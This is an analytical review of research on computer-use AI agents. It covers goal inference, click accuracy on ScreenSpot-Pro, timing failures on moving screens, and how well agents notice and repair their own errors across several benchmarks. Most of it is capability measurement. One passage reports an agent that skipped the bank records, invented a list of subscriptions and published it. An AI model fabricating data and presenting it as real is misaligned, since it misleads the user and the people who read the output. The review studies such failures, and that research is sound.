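*EgoUseBench* includes a test of the other kind, in which the agent no longer has to work out what the user wants. Chen and colleagues ran six models on the same 200 tasks with and without the video. Without it, the agent received the final goal in plain text, while the websites, actions and step limit stayed the same. Average success rose from 63.4% with the video to 86.1% without it, so failures fell by about 62%. Kimi K2.6 rose from 39.0% to 77.5%, and GPT-6.1 Terra from 87.0% to 94.0%.

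Changes in the goal during the task explain little of this. When agents received the whole video and every request before they started, they succeeded 64.2% of the time, about as often as when the information arrived gradually. Most of the difficulty was in connecting the video and the request to the right item.

The same models did much better when they received the information as text. Defenders of the access view could say they predicted this, but the text replaced some of the agent's reasoning as well as its perception. In one task, the wearer asks for the sweets "right next to" a blue bag, and the video shows a different brand on each side. An agent working from the video has to recognise that the request is ambiguous and ask which one the wearer means, whereas the text version gives the answer.

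Even with the goal stated in text, 74 of the 82 labelled failures were still linking errors, in which the agent chose something that didn't fit the goal. The agents could already read the page through its accessibility tree as well as a screenshot, so better access to the screen is unlikely to fix these errors.

Chen and colleagues also tried a smaller intervention on 30 tasks in which the scene changes. They alerted three models to the change, and in another version they also described the new scene. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 13 successes to 15 with the alert and 17 with the description added, while Terra and Kimi each gained at most one. The sample is small, but failing to notice the change doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

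Hints can also replace a single decision by the agent, which is how Hu and colleagues separate noticing a mistake from repairing it. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a full diagnosis on the 144 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They restored the computer to its state just before the step that caused the failure and let the agent continue. It completed 13.9% of the tasks without a diagnosis and 31.9% when its prompt included a person's account of what had gone wrong and what to do instead.

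The prompts differed in format as well as content, so Zhang and colleagues don't treat the gap as a clean measure of the diagnosis's effect. Still, a person's advice led to success in many attempts where a second try alone did not, which suggests Claude could have carried out the right action if it had thought of it. The agent corrected the original error in 75 of the 144 attempts but completed only 46 tasks, so in many of the others, the error the annotators had identified was not the only obstacle.

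## Whether agents see the screen correctly and act on the right thing

An agent that gets stuck on a screen may have missed the button it meant to click, misread some text, misjudged a shape or a video, or clicked after the screen had changed. Studies of agent failures often group these problems under "perception", but they have different causes, and agents have improved much faster on some than on others.

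### How a model aims a click

A language model produces a click as text, one token at a time. To press Save, it writes something like "click(1412, 86)", predicting the numbers from the screenshot and the text so far. Some models give coordinates in pixels, while others use a fixed scale, often from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, which the harness converts to pixels. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, one unit of that scale covers nearly four pixels, which is precise enough for clicking a button but coarse for lining up two edges in a drawing program.

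Training on recorded clicks teaches the model to reproduce exact digits, but the number of wrong digits is a poor measure of how far a click is from its target. If the recorded coordinate is 800, then 799 has every digit wrong but is only one pixel away, while 890 has one digit wrong and may land on a different button. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model proposes several points, the training program checks almost instantly which ones fall inside the target, and the model becomes more likely to produce points like those.

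### From 19% to 93% on professional software

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test of how accurately a model can point to the right control on a screen. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-screen image, mostly from professional software such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB. People who had used the programs for at least five years captured the screens during their normal work and drew a box around the right control. The model receives the image and an instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and answers with a point. Its score is the share of points that fall inside the box.

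The targets fill 0.07% of the image on average, compared with about 2% in the older ScreenSpot test, which used cropped screenshots. On a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, 0.07% is a square about 76 pixels wide. A person can easily see a target that size, but QwenVL, one of the first models that Li and colleagues tested, works with images of 448 by 448 pixels. Shrinking the screen to that width leaves the target about nine pixels wide. Sending a larger image doesn't necessarily help, because a model trained on small images does worse on much larger ones.

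The best model at launch was OS-Atlas-7B, which is specialised for finding controls and scored 18.9%. The general model GPT-4o scored 0.8%. OS-Atlas found 28.1% of the targets with text labels but only 4.0% of the unlabelled icons. Li and colleagues suggest that the meanings of professional icons rarely appear in the web data models learn from. UGround, another specialised model, fell from about 16% to 8% on the same screenshots when the instructions were in Chinese. Some misses that looked like poor aim therefore came from failing to understand what to look for.

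Li and colleagues improved OS-Atlas's results without further training. They had it predict the target's location, cropped the image around that point and ran it again on the crop, which raised its score to 40.2%. A crop 512 pixels wide showed too little of the surroundings and gave only 25.1%. ScreenSeekeR, which also uses GPT-4o to suggest where to search, reached 48.1%. When the task was to find the button for deleting a file, simple cropping led to a file tab in a code editor in the background. GPT-4o's suggestions led the search to the open file window and then to its toolbar. This is good evidence for the access view, because GPT-4o had useful knowledge of where programs usually put a delete button, even though it could click almost none of the targets itself.

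Reinforcement learning also needed little data. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes a model that learned to narrow its focus step by step. It scored 52.8% after training on 18,500 examples, whereas some competing models had used nearly 10 million. The same training raised the score of a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 11.9 points from 26.8%.

Later general models overtook these specialists. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores for three models working without tools:

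| Date | System | ScreenSpot-Pro score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 0.8% |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B with ScreenSeekeR | 48.1% |
| October 2025 | GUI-Spotlight | 52.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 76.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, no tools | 87.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 92.7% |

Scores from different sources are hard to compare. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* lists 86.3% for GPT-5.2, an older model than GPT-5.6 Sol, without giving the conditions. GPT-5.2 could probably crop or enlarge the image. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, written by the developers of the MAI-UI model, says that laboratories rarely disclose the image resolution, the coordinate system or whether the model could zoom.

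GPT-6 Astra had no zoom tool, so its lead of more than 90 points over GPT-4o came from the model itself, including any increase in the image size it accepts. It still misses about one target in 14. If a task needed 30 clicks this difficult and allowed no retries, Astra would get them all right about 10% of the time. In practice, most controls are larger, and an agent that misses can look at the next screenshot and try again.

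### The right plan with the wrong coordinates

Retrying doesn't help if the agent keeps missing in the same way. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) studied this problem in GTA1, a 2025 agent in which OpenAI's o3 proposes several actions in words and picks one, and a much smaller model, GTA1-7B, turns that action into coordinates. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the agent repeated a correct plan with the wrong coordinates. The study covered 39 OSWorld tasks, so that is at most nine failures.

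In one of them, the agent had to open a folder in the code editor VS Code. The planner correctly wrote that it should click the blue "Open" button, but GTA1-7B never found the button, and the attempt ran out of steps after 100. Another task was to make Bing the default search engine. The planner tried to scroll through the list of search engines in the settings, but GTA1-7B kept choosing points near the browser's tabs. The planner detected that the list wasn't changing and abandoned the approach after 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

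Splitting planning and aiming between two models partly explains why noticing the misses didn't help. GTA1-7B receives only the current screenshot and the planner's instruction, with no record of earlier clicks. If the screen hasn't changed and the planner repeats its instruction, GTA1-7B gets nearly the same input and is likely to choose nearly the same place to click. A single model that both plans and aims can see its earlier misses in its history and correct for them.

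Abhyankar and colleagues also found that in failed attempts of more than 50 steps, the agent spent 66% of the steps in loops caused by bad aim. It recovered from 54% of these loops, but in most of the others it abandoned a sound plan.

By 2026 the leading agents no longer needed a second model to work out where to click. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, few of the genuine failures began with a misplaced click, and the ScreenSpot-Pro results leave little doubt that agents' clicks have become far more accurate.

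Like o3's gains with Jedi-7B, this favours the modest form of the access argument, because GTA1's planner often knew what to click.

### Reading a receipt and rebuilding a bracket

An agent can click accurately and still enter the wrong number. One *OSWorld 2.0* task asks for an expense claim after a conference trip, and the evidence includes a real Airbnb receipt. The receipt lists four nights at $461.50 each, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total of $2,353.99. The agent has to pick out the total, match it to a bank charge and put the expense in the right category.

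In the attempt that *OSWorld 2.0* describes in detail, the agent worked through the receipts and bank records, submitted the claim after 492 steps, and earned 76% of the points. It lost the rest mainly over the location used for the daily allowance and some missing images in the attachments, so misreading the amounts doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Models have very recently become better at reading denser material. On a test of transcribing string quartets from sheet music, where a symbol's height on the page changes its meaning, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 and its previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.19.

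Shapes are harder to get right than printed numbers. Another *OSWorld 2.0* task gives the agent an engineering drawing of a support bracket and asks it to rebuild the part in FreeCAD, a 3D design program. The drawing shows the bracket from several sides, with dimensions marked on each view. The agent read the drawing and wrote a Python script in FreeCAD's console to create the part. It compared the result with a reference picture, revised the script twice and exported the model after about 200 steps.

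The finished bracket looked right, with the base plate, holes, curved walls and main cylinder all present and the overall size mostly correct. But the cylinder's diameter and the U-shaped slots were wrong, so the attempt earned only 35% of the points. *OSWorld 2.0* concluded that agents didn't consistently connect each feature in the drawing with its dimensions and the shape they built.

Better access would probably not have fixed this. The agent could view the drawing at any magnification, and it built the part with code, so mouse accuracy hardly mattered. But poor vision may not have been the only cause. FreeCAD can report a cylinder's exact diameter, and the agent could have compared that number with the drawing, as a careful human designer would, instead of judging the part by its appearance.

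Agents did not do much worse on tasks like this than on the benchmark as a whole. On the 45 tasks that require precise judgement of space or layout, GPT-5.5 earned 51.2% of the points, slightly above its average for all tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9%, about five points below its own average. An agent can go wrong before it reaches the spatial part of a task, so these scores don't isolate spatial skill, but they don't suggest that agents have particular trouble with spatial tasks.

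Newer models may also have improved at it. On BenchCAD, a benchmark of computer-aided design, OpenAI reports 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude's score rose from 67.5% with Fable 5 to 84.3% with Fable 5.1. Gains that large between successive models are consistent with a deficit that training can reduce. We can't infer from them whether Astra would get the bracket right, because that task also requires the agent to choose a method and check its own work over hundreds of steps.

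With video, agents may also lack access to the information they need. In one *OSWorld 2.0* editing task, agents inferred the required edit from still frames, which left out much of that information, including the timing of the transitions. They might have failed even if they had watched the video. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to mask the spiders in a video. It missed one of the spider regions that the checker sampled and masked too much of the background elsewhere, which looks more like poor visual judgement than a lack of information.

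### Easy for people, hard for agents

*OSWorld 2.0* finds that most tasks that are easy for people are not easy for agents, and attributes this to such demands. It counts a task as easy for people if a skilled user needs less than 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five tested models average more than 70% of the points. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were of medium difficulty for agents and 44.4% were hard. Agents did worst on the tasks that took people longest, but they also struggled with many short ones.

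The 11.1% figure makes agents look worse than it should. It comes from a small group of tasks. The published percentages fit a group of 9, 18 or 27, so the tasks that were easy for both may number only one, two or three. The average also includes Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3, which each earned about 22% of the points on the whole benchmark. Suppose these two earned 20% on a particular task and the other three models did it perfectly:

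(3 × 100% + 2 × 20%) / 5 = 68%

The task would still not count as easy for agents, so the comparison doesn't show that the best agents struggle with nearly nine in ten tasks that people find easy.

The gap itself is believable, though, because some actions that take people almost no thought, such as closing a pop-up that moves, don't suit the way agents work.

### A button that has moved

In that task, a user planning a holiday in Paris asks the agent to open a hotel's booking page and select a suite. An advertisement covers the search results and drifts around the screen. The agent takes a screenshot and works out the coordinates of the Close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. The *OSWorld 2.0* case study shows the advertisement in three different places in consecutive screenshots, and the agent misses each time.

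The delay makes this kind of miss almost inevitable. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* that an agent on OSWorld acts 6.51 seconds after the screenshot on average. If the Close button is 30 pixels wide, a click aimed at its centre lands only when the button moves less than 15 pixels in that time, or slower than about 2.3 pixels per second. If the button moved at 100 pixels per second, the agent would have to act within 0.15 seconds.

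An agent could aim ahead of a moving button, but a single screenshot doesn't show the button's speed or direction. The usual formal description of the task leaves out this problem because it assumes the computer changes state only when the agent acts. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (2026) argues that this description can't represent a screen with a playing video, and replaces it with one in which the state changes continuously and the agent chooses whether to look at a single frame or a stretch of video.

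The data in *OSWorld 2.0* suggest that its claim about the moving pop-up, that it is a structural limit of working from screenshots and no amount of extra reasoning can make up for it, is too strong. In another attempt at the same task, Claude Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement and reached the checkout. A capable agent can also sometimes find a way to avoid having to react quickly. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game, which requires quick jumps, by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. It completed half of the six tasks with continuously changing screens, compared with 13% of the whole benchmark, though six tasks are too few to show that it is good at them.

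### Letting the agent watch

If these failures come from the screenshot loop, an unchanged model should do much better when it can observe the screen continuously. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, tested this with a software layer that works with existing models. It samples the screen about three times a second, passes on up to five frames in which something has changed, and transcribes speech. At each step, the model writes a short description of anything new, and the software keeps these notes after it discards the images.

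Li and Shi tested eight models on 100 browser tasks designed to be impossible from still screenshots alone, such as following a meeting or responding to a message that soon disappears. Every model improved, most of them by 17 to 48 percentage points, with no retraining. In one task, the agent had to count how many of the customer reviews rotating on a page contained the word "excellent". Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted each review as it appeared and gave the correct answer, two, after three steps.

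This is one of the clearest cases of access releasing an ability that models already had. The models could understand speech and changing images once the software converted these into text and still frames. But Li and Shi chose tasks that required the missing information, so the size of the gain doesn't indicate how often agents need such information in ordinary office work. Part of the gain also came from hearing rather than from seeing the screen.

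More access didn't always help. Which frames the software selected made little difference, and most of the benefit appeared only after the model turned them into notes. The additional frames lowered Gemini 3 Flash's performance, apparently because they diluted its attention to the rest of its input. In browser games, the time needed to process the extra observations could outweigh their benefit. Li and Shi say their software suits work at a human pace rather than real-time interaction.

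Su and colleagues tried to reduce the delay instead. Their system, NightWatch, uses a small 0.8-billion-parameter model to monitor the screen while the main agent reasons. It can interrupt the agent's reasoning when a dialog appears, cancel a click if its target has disappeared, and wake the agent as soon as a page has loaded. The main model, its prompt and its available actions stay the same.

On 49 changing web pages from Li and Shi's benchmark, NightWatch raised a large agent's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%, or about two more tasks, but didn't raise a smaller agent's. On 100 ordinary OSWorld tasks, the success rate went from 66.3% to 68.0%, which Su and colleagues treat as no real change, so badly timed clicks probably weren't causing many failures on those tasks. The agent did spend a third less time on everything except reasoning.

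NightWatch's small gain on changing pages makes sense. Cancelling a late click keeps the agent from pressing the wrong thing, but the agent must then observe the page and choose an action again, and by then a moving button will have moved again. Continuous observation keeps the agent from missing events, but hitting a moving target also requires a quick decision. People coordinate their eyes and hands fast enough to do this without planning each movement. A harness can't give that speed to a large model that needs several seconds to choose an action.

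Timing failures come only partly from the interface. An agent that misses a notification between screenshots lacks access to it, and Li and Shi's results show that developers can often fix this without changing the model. An agent that reacts too slowly is limited by the model's speed, even if it knows what to do. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) adds that the result depends on when the screen changes, when the agent sees it and when the computer receives the action, as well as how long the agent thinks. In four attempts at a moving-balloon task, the agent took equally long to decide but failed for four different reasons.

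Agents also have to balance speed against the detail they need to click accurately. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of frontier models on real-time tasks, shrinks a 1,920 by 1,080 screen to 768 by 432 pixels to save processing time. That keeps only 16% of the pixels, so the harness marks the available targets to compensate.

Agents now complete whole tasks much faster, but this doesn't show that they react sooner to changes on the screen, such as a button that moves, because an agent can also save time by taking fewer steps. In OpenAI's simulations of *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. When OpenAI released Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could fill out forms and move through web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026).

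## Whether agents can notice and repair their mistakes

An agent that misreads a receipt or clicks on an advertisement can still finish its task if it notices and corrects the mistake. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 986 OSWorld attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and identified 1,202 errors. The agents resolved 54.8% of these without outside help, typically within two steps. In one web task, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% of its errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, fixed 65.9%. The gap was about the same on tasks where all three models went wrong.

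When agents made errors, they did no better if they repaired only some of them than if they repaired none. They completed the task in 60.0% of attempts where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. One remaining error is often enough to fail a strict check, so an agent can be good at correcting errors and still fail because of the few it misses.

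Two studies published in October 2026 examine why agents don't fix their errors. *Lost in Recovery* concludes that agents can recover but don't. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, by Hu and colleagues, concludes that agents can't find their mistakes and often can't repair them even when someone points them out.

### Finding the way back

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) built a test called RETRACE from tasks that an agent has already completed. They replay the agent's recorded actions three times and keep the attempt only if every replay succeeds, so that they can rely on the same actions to produce the same result. They then restore the computer to a point partway through the task, which serves as the target. A copy of the same model deliberately does something unrelated to the task, and the agent must return the computer to the target within a fixed number of steps.

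Matching screenshots can't prove that the agent has succeeded, because a changed setting or an overwritten file may not be visible. Bang and colleagues therefore also replay the rest of the original attempt from wherever the agent stopped. Suppose the original took 12 actions and the target came after the sixth. The agent has restored the computer if

Φ(T(… T(T(f(s), a₇), a₈) …, a₁₂)) = 1

Here s is the derailed state, f(s) is the state the agent leaves the computer in, T gives the state that follows an action, and Φ is the task's checker. If the agent has left the wrong paragraph selected, action 7 will change the wrong text and the checker will reject the result.

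In one condition, the agent received no instruction to go back and simply continued with the task. On OSWorld it rarely restored the target:

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
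| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that agents neither tend to recover from mistakes nor can do so on their own. But the strongest models did worse when given more steps, which would be odd if they were struggling to get back to the earlier state. A likelier explanation is that some of them fixed the mistake and kept working. After ten steps, such an agent would be well past the target state, and replaying actions 7 to 12 would repeat work it had already done. The test would then record a failure even though the agent was on course to finish. The low rates therefore show that agents seldom return to an earlier state and stop there when they have not been asked to.

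In the other condition, the agent received explicit instructions to recover. The prompt identified the step where the error had occurred and included a screenshot labelled as the state to return to, with an instruction to compare a fresh screenshot with it before finishing. Most versions also included a record or summary of the earlier steps. Success rose by an average of 17.86 points across OSWorld and a similar benchmark for Windows. The general models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B) gained most. Because changing the prompt was enough to raise success, Bang and colleagues call the ability to recover "latent rather than absent".

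That fairly describes what the agents did, but the prompt had already told them that something had gone wrong and given them a picture of where they should be. In most of the tests, the mistake was also only one action old and had led to a plainly different screen. The instructions brought out the ability to navigate back to a known screen. An agent working alone would first have to notice the error and work out the right state.

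The gains were much smaller when Bang and colleagues used recovery during complete OSWorld tasks. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, watched for errors and chose the step to return to, and the agent then tried to get back there:

| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% | 71.81% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% | 41.56% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% | 51.55% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% | 15.74% |

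Each figure is the average of two runs. Claude's gain is about five tasks, and its scores with recovery had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so Claude may not have improved. EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which are specialised for computer use, got worse. A failed recovery can confuse an agent more than the original mistake did. In one case, the agent scrolled as if a list of fonts were open, although a terminal window was covering the screen.

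Software can sometimes return the computer to an earlier state for the agent. Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA had failed, restored the computer to an earlier point by replaying the recorded actions, and let the agent try again. This worked better than restarting the task, especially on the first few retries. EvoCUA could evidently use a good earlier state that it couldn't reach by itself, so an undo function in the harness would release some ability, at least where actions can be undone.

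### Restarting agents inside their own failures

Real mistakes are often much harder to see than the ones in RETRACE. Hu and colleagues describe an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B whose user wanted a memo listing the most expensive recurring charges on a bank account, followed by a joking post about them on a professional network. The bank's page listed seven automatic payments, but the agent opened none of them. It left the bank at step 14 after looking only at the user's investments. At step 32 it wrote a memo about four subscriptions it had made up, including Netflix and a gym. It saved the memo and published the invented list at step 64, and every screen along the way looked normal.

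The task comes from *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that simulates the computer of one fictional person, Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*. It has 17 web applications modelled on familiar services, with 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and years of orders and appointments that are consistent with one another. The 184 tasks are based on requests from users of OpenClaw. An AI judge checks each attempt against a list of criteria, and the agent must meet all of them.

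Scores on the benchmark can also vary widely with the test setup. In June 2026, Jang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 completed 29.3% of the tasks. Hu and colleagues later measured 85.0% for the same model on the same tasks, using OpenAI's Codex as the harness, a larger step budget and a different judge. No one has worked out how much each change contributed, and a more lenient judge could account for part of the gap. But the gap is far larger than o3's gain from Jedi-7B on OSWorld, and it suggests GPT-5.5 could do much more of this work than the first result implied.

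To study recovery, Hu and colleagues ran six models three times on every task and kept only tasks that a model had failed all three times, which gave them 619 failures. Human annotators found the root-cause step in each one and repaired any unrelated earlier slips, so that only one serious error remained. The researchers then replayed the attempt up to the error, or to a point 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after it, and handed control back to the same model. They left out any restart point at which the original agent had already recognised the failure. The resulting test, OS-RecoveryEval, has 2,250 starting states.

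The model took over from each state three times, first with no hint, then with a warning that an earlier step contained an error, and finally with a prompt that gave the number of the faulty step, the application involved and the type of error.

### A warning or a location

The three strongest models account for 383 of the states, which come from 137 separate failures:

| Model | States | No hint | Warning | Location and type |
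| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 33 | 42 | 57 |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 21 | 32 | 55 |
| Total | 383 | 69 | 93 | 141 |
| Share recovered | | 18.0% | 24.3% | 36.8% |

Warning the agents that something was wrong added 24 recoveries, and giving them the error's location and type added another 48, which suggests that knowing an error existed was often not enough. Without a hint, the agents mentioned a problem in the earlier work in about a third of the states. The warning was new information in the other two thirds, but the agents rarely traced the error from it alone. Each condition had only one run per state, so the totals are more reliable than comparisons of individual cases.

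Recovery depended heavily on the type of error. When agents took over immediately after the error, the six models together recovered 48 times without a hint, 33 of them from execution errors, such as typing in the wrong place. Neither hint increased the number of recoveries from execution errors. The warning mostly helped with perception errors, because alerted agents looked again at details they had misread. Agents recovered from planning errors only when they were told the error's location. They recovered from 19 this way, so they could carry out a better plan once they knew which step to reconsider.

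That is good evidence of unused ability, though the hint supplied part of the diagnosis. An agent told that it invented data at step 32 knows nearly everything about what went wrong, while an agent told only that step 32 was faulty would still have to work out why.

Noticing a mistake also doesn't guarantee that an agent can act on it. In an earlier study, *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) restarted agents up to five steps after mistakes that agents had made on OSWorld. GPT-5.1 recognised the error straight away in 33.9% of cases, and it completed 23.4% of the tasks when it took over directly after the mistake. With Jedi-7B choosing where to click, it recognised errors about as often (34.6%) but completed more than twice as many tasks (55.8%). Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised almost twice as many errors (65.4%) but completed about the same share of tasks (55.1%).

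Much of GPT-5.1's apparently poor recovery was due to difficulty with the mouse. But even with Jedi-7B's help, its success rate fell to 29.1% when it took control five steps after the mistake. Bu and colleagues suggest that by then the computer's state is further from what it should be and the agent's own record misleads it.

### Patching the last program

In the subscription task, an agent that looks only at the final screen might delete or reword the post. To repair the task, it would have to go back to the bank, read the seven payments and rewrite the memo. In 1,539 of the states Hu and colleagues studied, the error had spread from one application to another. Without a hint, agents returned to the application where the error began only 33% of the time. Otherwise they worked on the later results, which Hu and colleagues call "symptom patching". No agent recovered without going back to the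 source.

The share of agents that went back to the right program rose to 39% with a warning and to 93% when they were told where the mistake was. But only about one in ten of the agents that went back then completed the task, with or without a hint. Most of these states came from the three weaker open models, so the low repair rate reflects their performance more than that of GPT-5.5 or Claude.

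Recovery also became rarer the longer an error had gone unnoticed. Adding up the published counts for the three strongest models gives these results without hints:

| Steps since the error | States | Recovered | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 137 | 32 | 23.4% |
| 5 | 86 | 17 | 19.8% |
| 10 | 66 | 11 | 16.7% |
| 15 | 45 | 6 | 13.3% |
| 20 | 30 | 3 | 10.0% |
| 25 | 19 | 0 | 0.0% |

The harness kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, so 25 steps after a mistake, the agent could no longer see the screen where it had made it. None of the six models recovered from any of the 180 states tested at that point. Hu and colleagues attribute much of this drop in recovery to the missing screenshot.

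They may be right, but the numbers for the strongest models are too small to show a sudden drop. If the recovery rate had stayed at 10%, the chance of seeing no recoveries in 19 states would still be

0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. The longer distances also include only errors that had stayed hidden for that long, and such errors are presumably harder to find even with every screenshot available.

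Hu and colleagues held the screenshot limit at 20 throughout, so they didn't test whether keeping more would help agents recover. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot takes up to 1,800 tokens, so keeping all of them from a 60-step task would take up to about 108,000 tokens, which many current models can hold. If recovery at 25 steps improved with the full record, the harness's limit would explain the collapse; otherwise, agents would be failing to use evidence they still had.

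### Training on repairs

Computer-use models learn mostly from successful attempts, which contain few serious mistakes to undo. Hu and colleagues developed a method called ReRail to build training examples that fill that gap. They linked OSWorld tasks so that the result of one became the input of the next, and recorded the correct value at every stage. When an agent failed one of these longer tasks, software could compare its work with the correct values and locate the first lasting error.

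The model they wanted to train, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then tried to repair the failure. It had up to 24 attempts, with hints that became more specific, from the number of the faulty step to the exact records affected. If every attempt failed, a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, got one. Hu and colleagues kept the first repair that passed the final check and removed the hints, so that the training example showed a model finding and fixing the error unprompted. This produced 8,577 examples, and Qwen made 78.4% of the repairs.

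They compared several kinds of training, testing each model without hints:

| Training | Noticed the error | Recovered | Completed from a clean start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.8% | 0.35% | 9.2% |
| Clean demonstrations | 22.2% | 0.35% | 13.8% |
| Repairs, with the hints left in | 17.0% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| Repairs, from unchecked tasks | 23.8% | 13.0% | 17.2% |
| Repairs, full method | 31.9% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

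With the full method, the model recovered from 59 of 571 states, up from 2. The same amount of training on error-free demonstrations made it better at the tasks but no better at recovering.

The model trained on unchecked tasks recovered most often because it habitually went back and redid its earlier work. This habit helps on the test, where every state contains an error, but from a clean start it wastes steps and can undo good work. A recovery score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of false alarms, or at least of how the agent performs when nothing has gone wrong.

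The full method also improved how the model worked from the beginning of a task. One user asked for his usual order from a salad restaurant. Kimi-K3 went straight to the menu and put together an order with no evidence that it was the usual one. The trained Qwen model then took over, opened the user's past orders and found that half of them included the same salad. This corrected a mistake, but it mostly reflects a habit of looking for evidence before acting, which helps whether or not anything has gone wrong.

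The training was light by the standards of the field, taking one pass through the examples and 18 hours on 64 processors. The model had produced most of the repairs itself, which seems to favour the view that the ability was latent, but it had needed many attempts and detailed hints on tasks built for the purpose. On the MyPCBench failures, the untrained model recovered only 16 of the 571 states even when told the location and type of the error. After training, it recovered 59 with no hint. Besides prompting the model to look for mistakes, the training must therefore have made it better at repairing them and at completing the tasks in general.

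The trained model recovered from 16% of its states directly after the error and 5% after 15 steps, but from none after 20 or 25.

Bang and colleagues found that EvoCUA almost never returned to earlier states on OSWorld, even when told to, and suggested that training only on successful attempts weakens a model's ability to recover. But in the study by Hu and colleagues, clean demonstrations slightly increased the share of errors the model noticed, and its recovery rate was already too close to zero to fall. EvoCUA also recovered from 4.6% of its own failures, compared with 0.35% for the untrained Qwen model. Specialised training may have made EvoCUA worse at following an unusual instruction to go back without weakening its ability to correct its own work.

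### Errors that remain after someone names them

The three strongest models failed to complete 242 of the 383 states, or 63%, even when given the location and type of the error. They may have lacked the ability to make these repairs, but there are two other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the tasks were too hard for the models. The test includes only tasks that a model had failed three times from a clean start, so removing one error may have led it to the next. This often happened when Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a person's diagnosis. These failures still suggest that the models lack some ability, but that ability may have little to do with recovering from mistakes.

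The other explanation is that no agent could have repaired the mistake. By definition, the task was still possible just before the root-cause step, but it may not have been possible afterwards. Once the agent has published a false list of subscriptions, it can delete the post, but people may already have read it.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests whether agents can notice and repair their mistakes. The agents work only through text and software commands, on jobs such as changing a customer's phone plan. The study uses 129 errors, all from agents' own attempts. Before testing the agents, the researchers tried to establish whether each error could be fixed. They carried out a working fix for 57, proved that 15 could not be fixed, and could not settle the other 57. They then gave each agent no help, a notice that it had made an error, the location of the error, or a repair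 plan.

The strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, faced 75 of these errors:

| Help | Corrected the error | Also finished the job properly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 16% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% |
| Location | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% |

To finish properly, the agent had to complete the original task and tell the customer, if there was one, about the error. Telling most of the other models that they had made an error, or where it was, made almost no difference. None of these agents had to read a screen or aim a mouse, so poor access to an interface can't explain their failures.

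Dokme and colleagues had a working fix for only 37 of the 75 errors, or 49%. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% of the 75, so it could carry out most of the repairs known to be possible. Without a plan, it corrected about half as many. For this model, at least, diagnosing an error was a bigger obstacle to recovery than correcting it. Finishing the task after the correction was a further obstacle.

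Whether that missing diagnosis counts as latent capability depends on who has to supply it. Any harness could add a warning to the prompt, so the capability a warning releases is latent by any reasonable definition. For the three strongest models on MyPCBench, the warning added 6 points. Giving the location and type of the error added another 12.5, but a harness can do this only after something has found the faulty step. The automatic tools that Zhang and colleagues tested usually failed to find it. Until agents or their monitors can find faulty steps reliably, an employer gets little benefit from an agent's ability to repair errors that a person has diagnosed.

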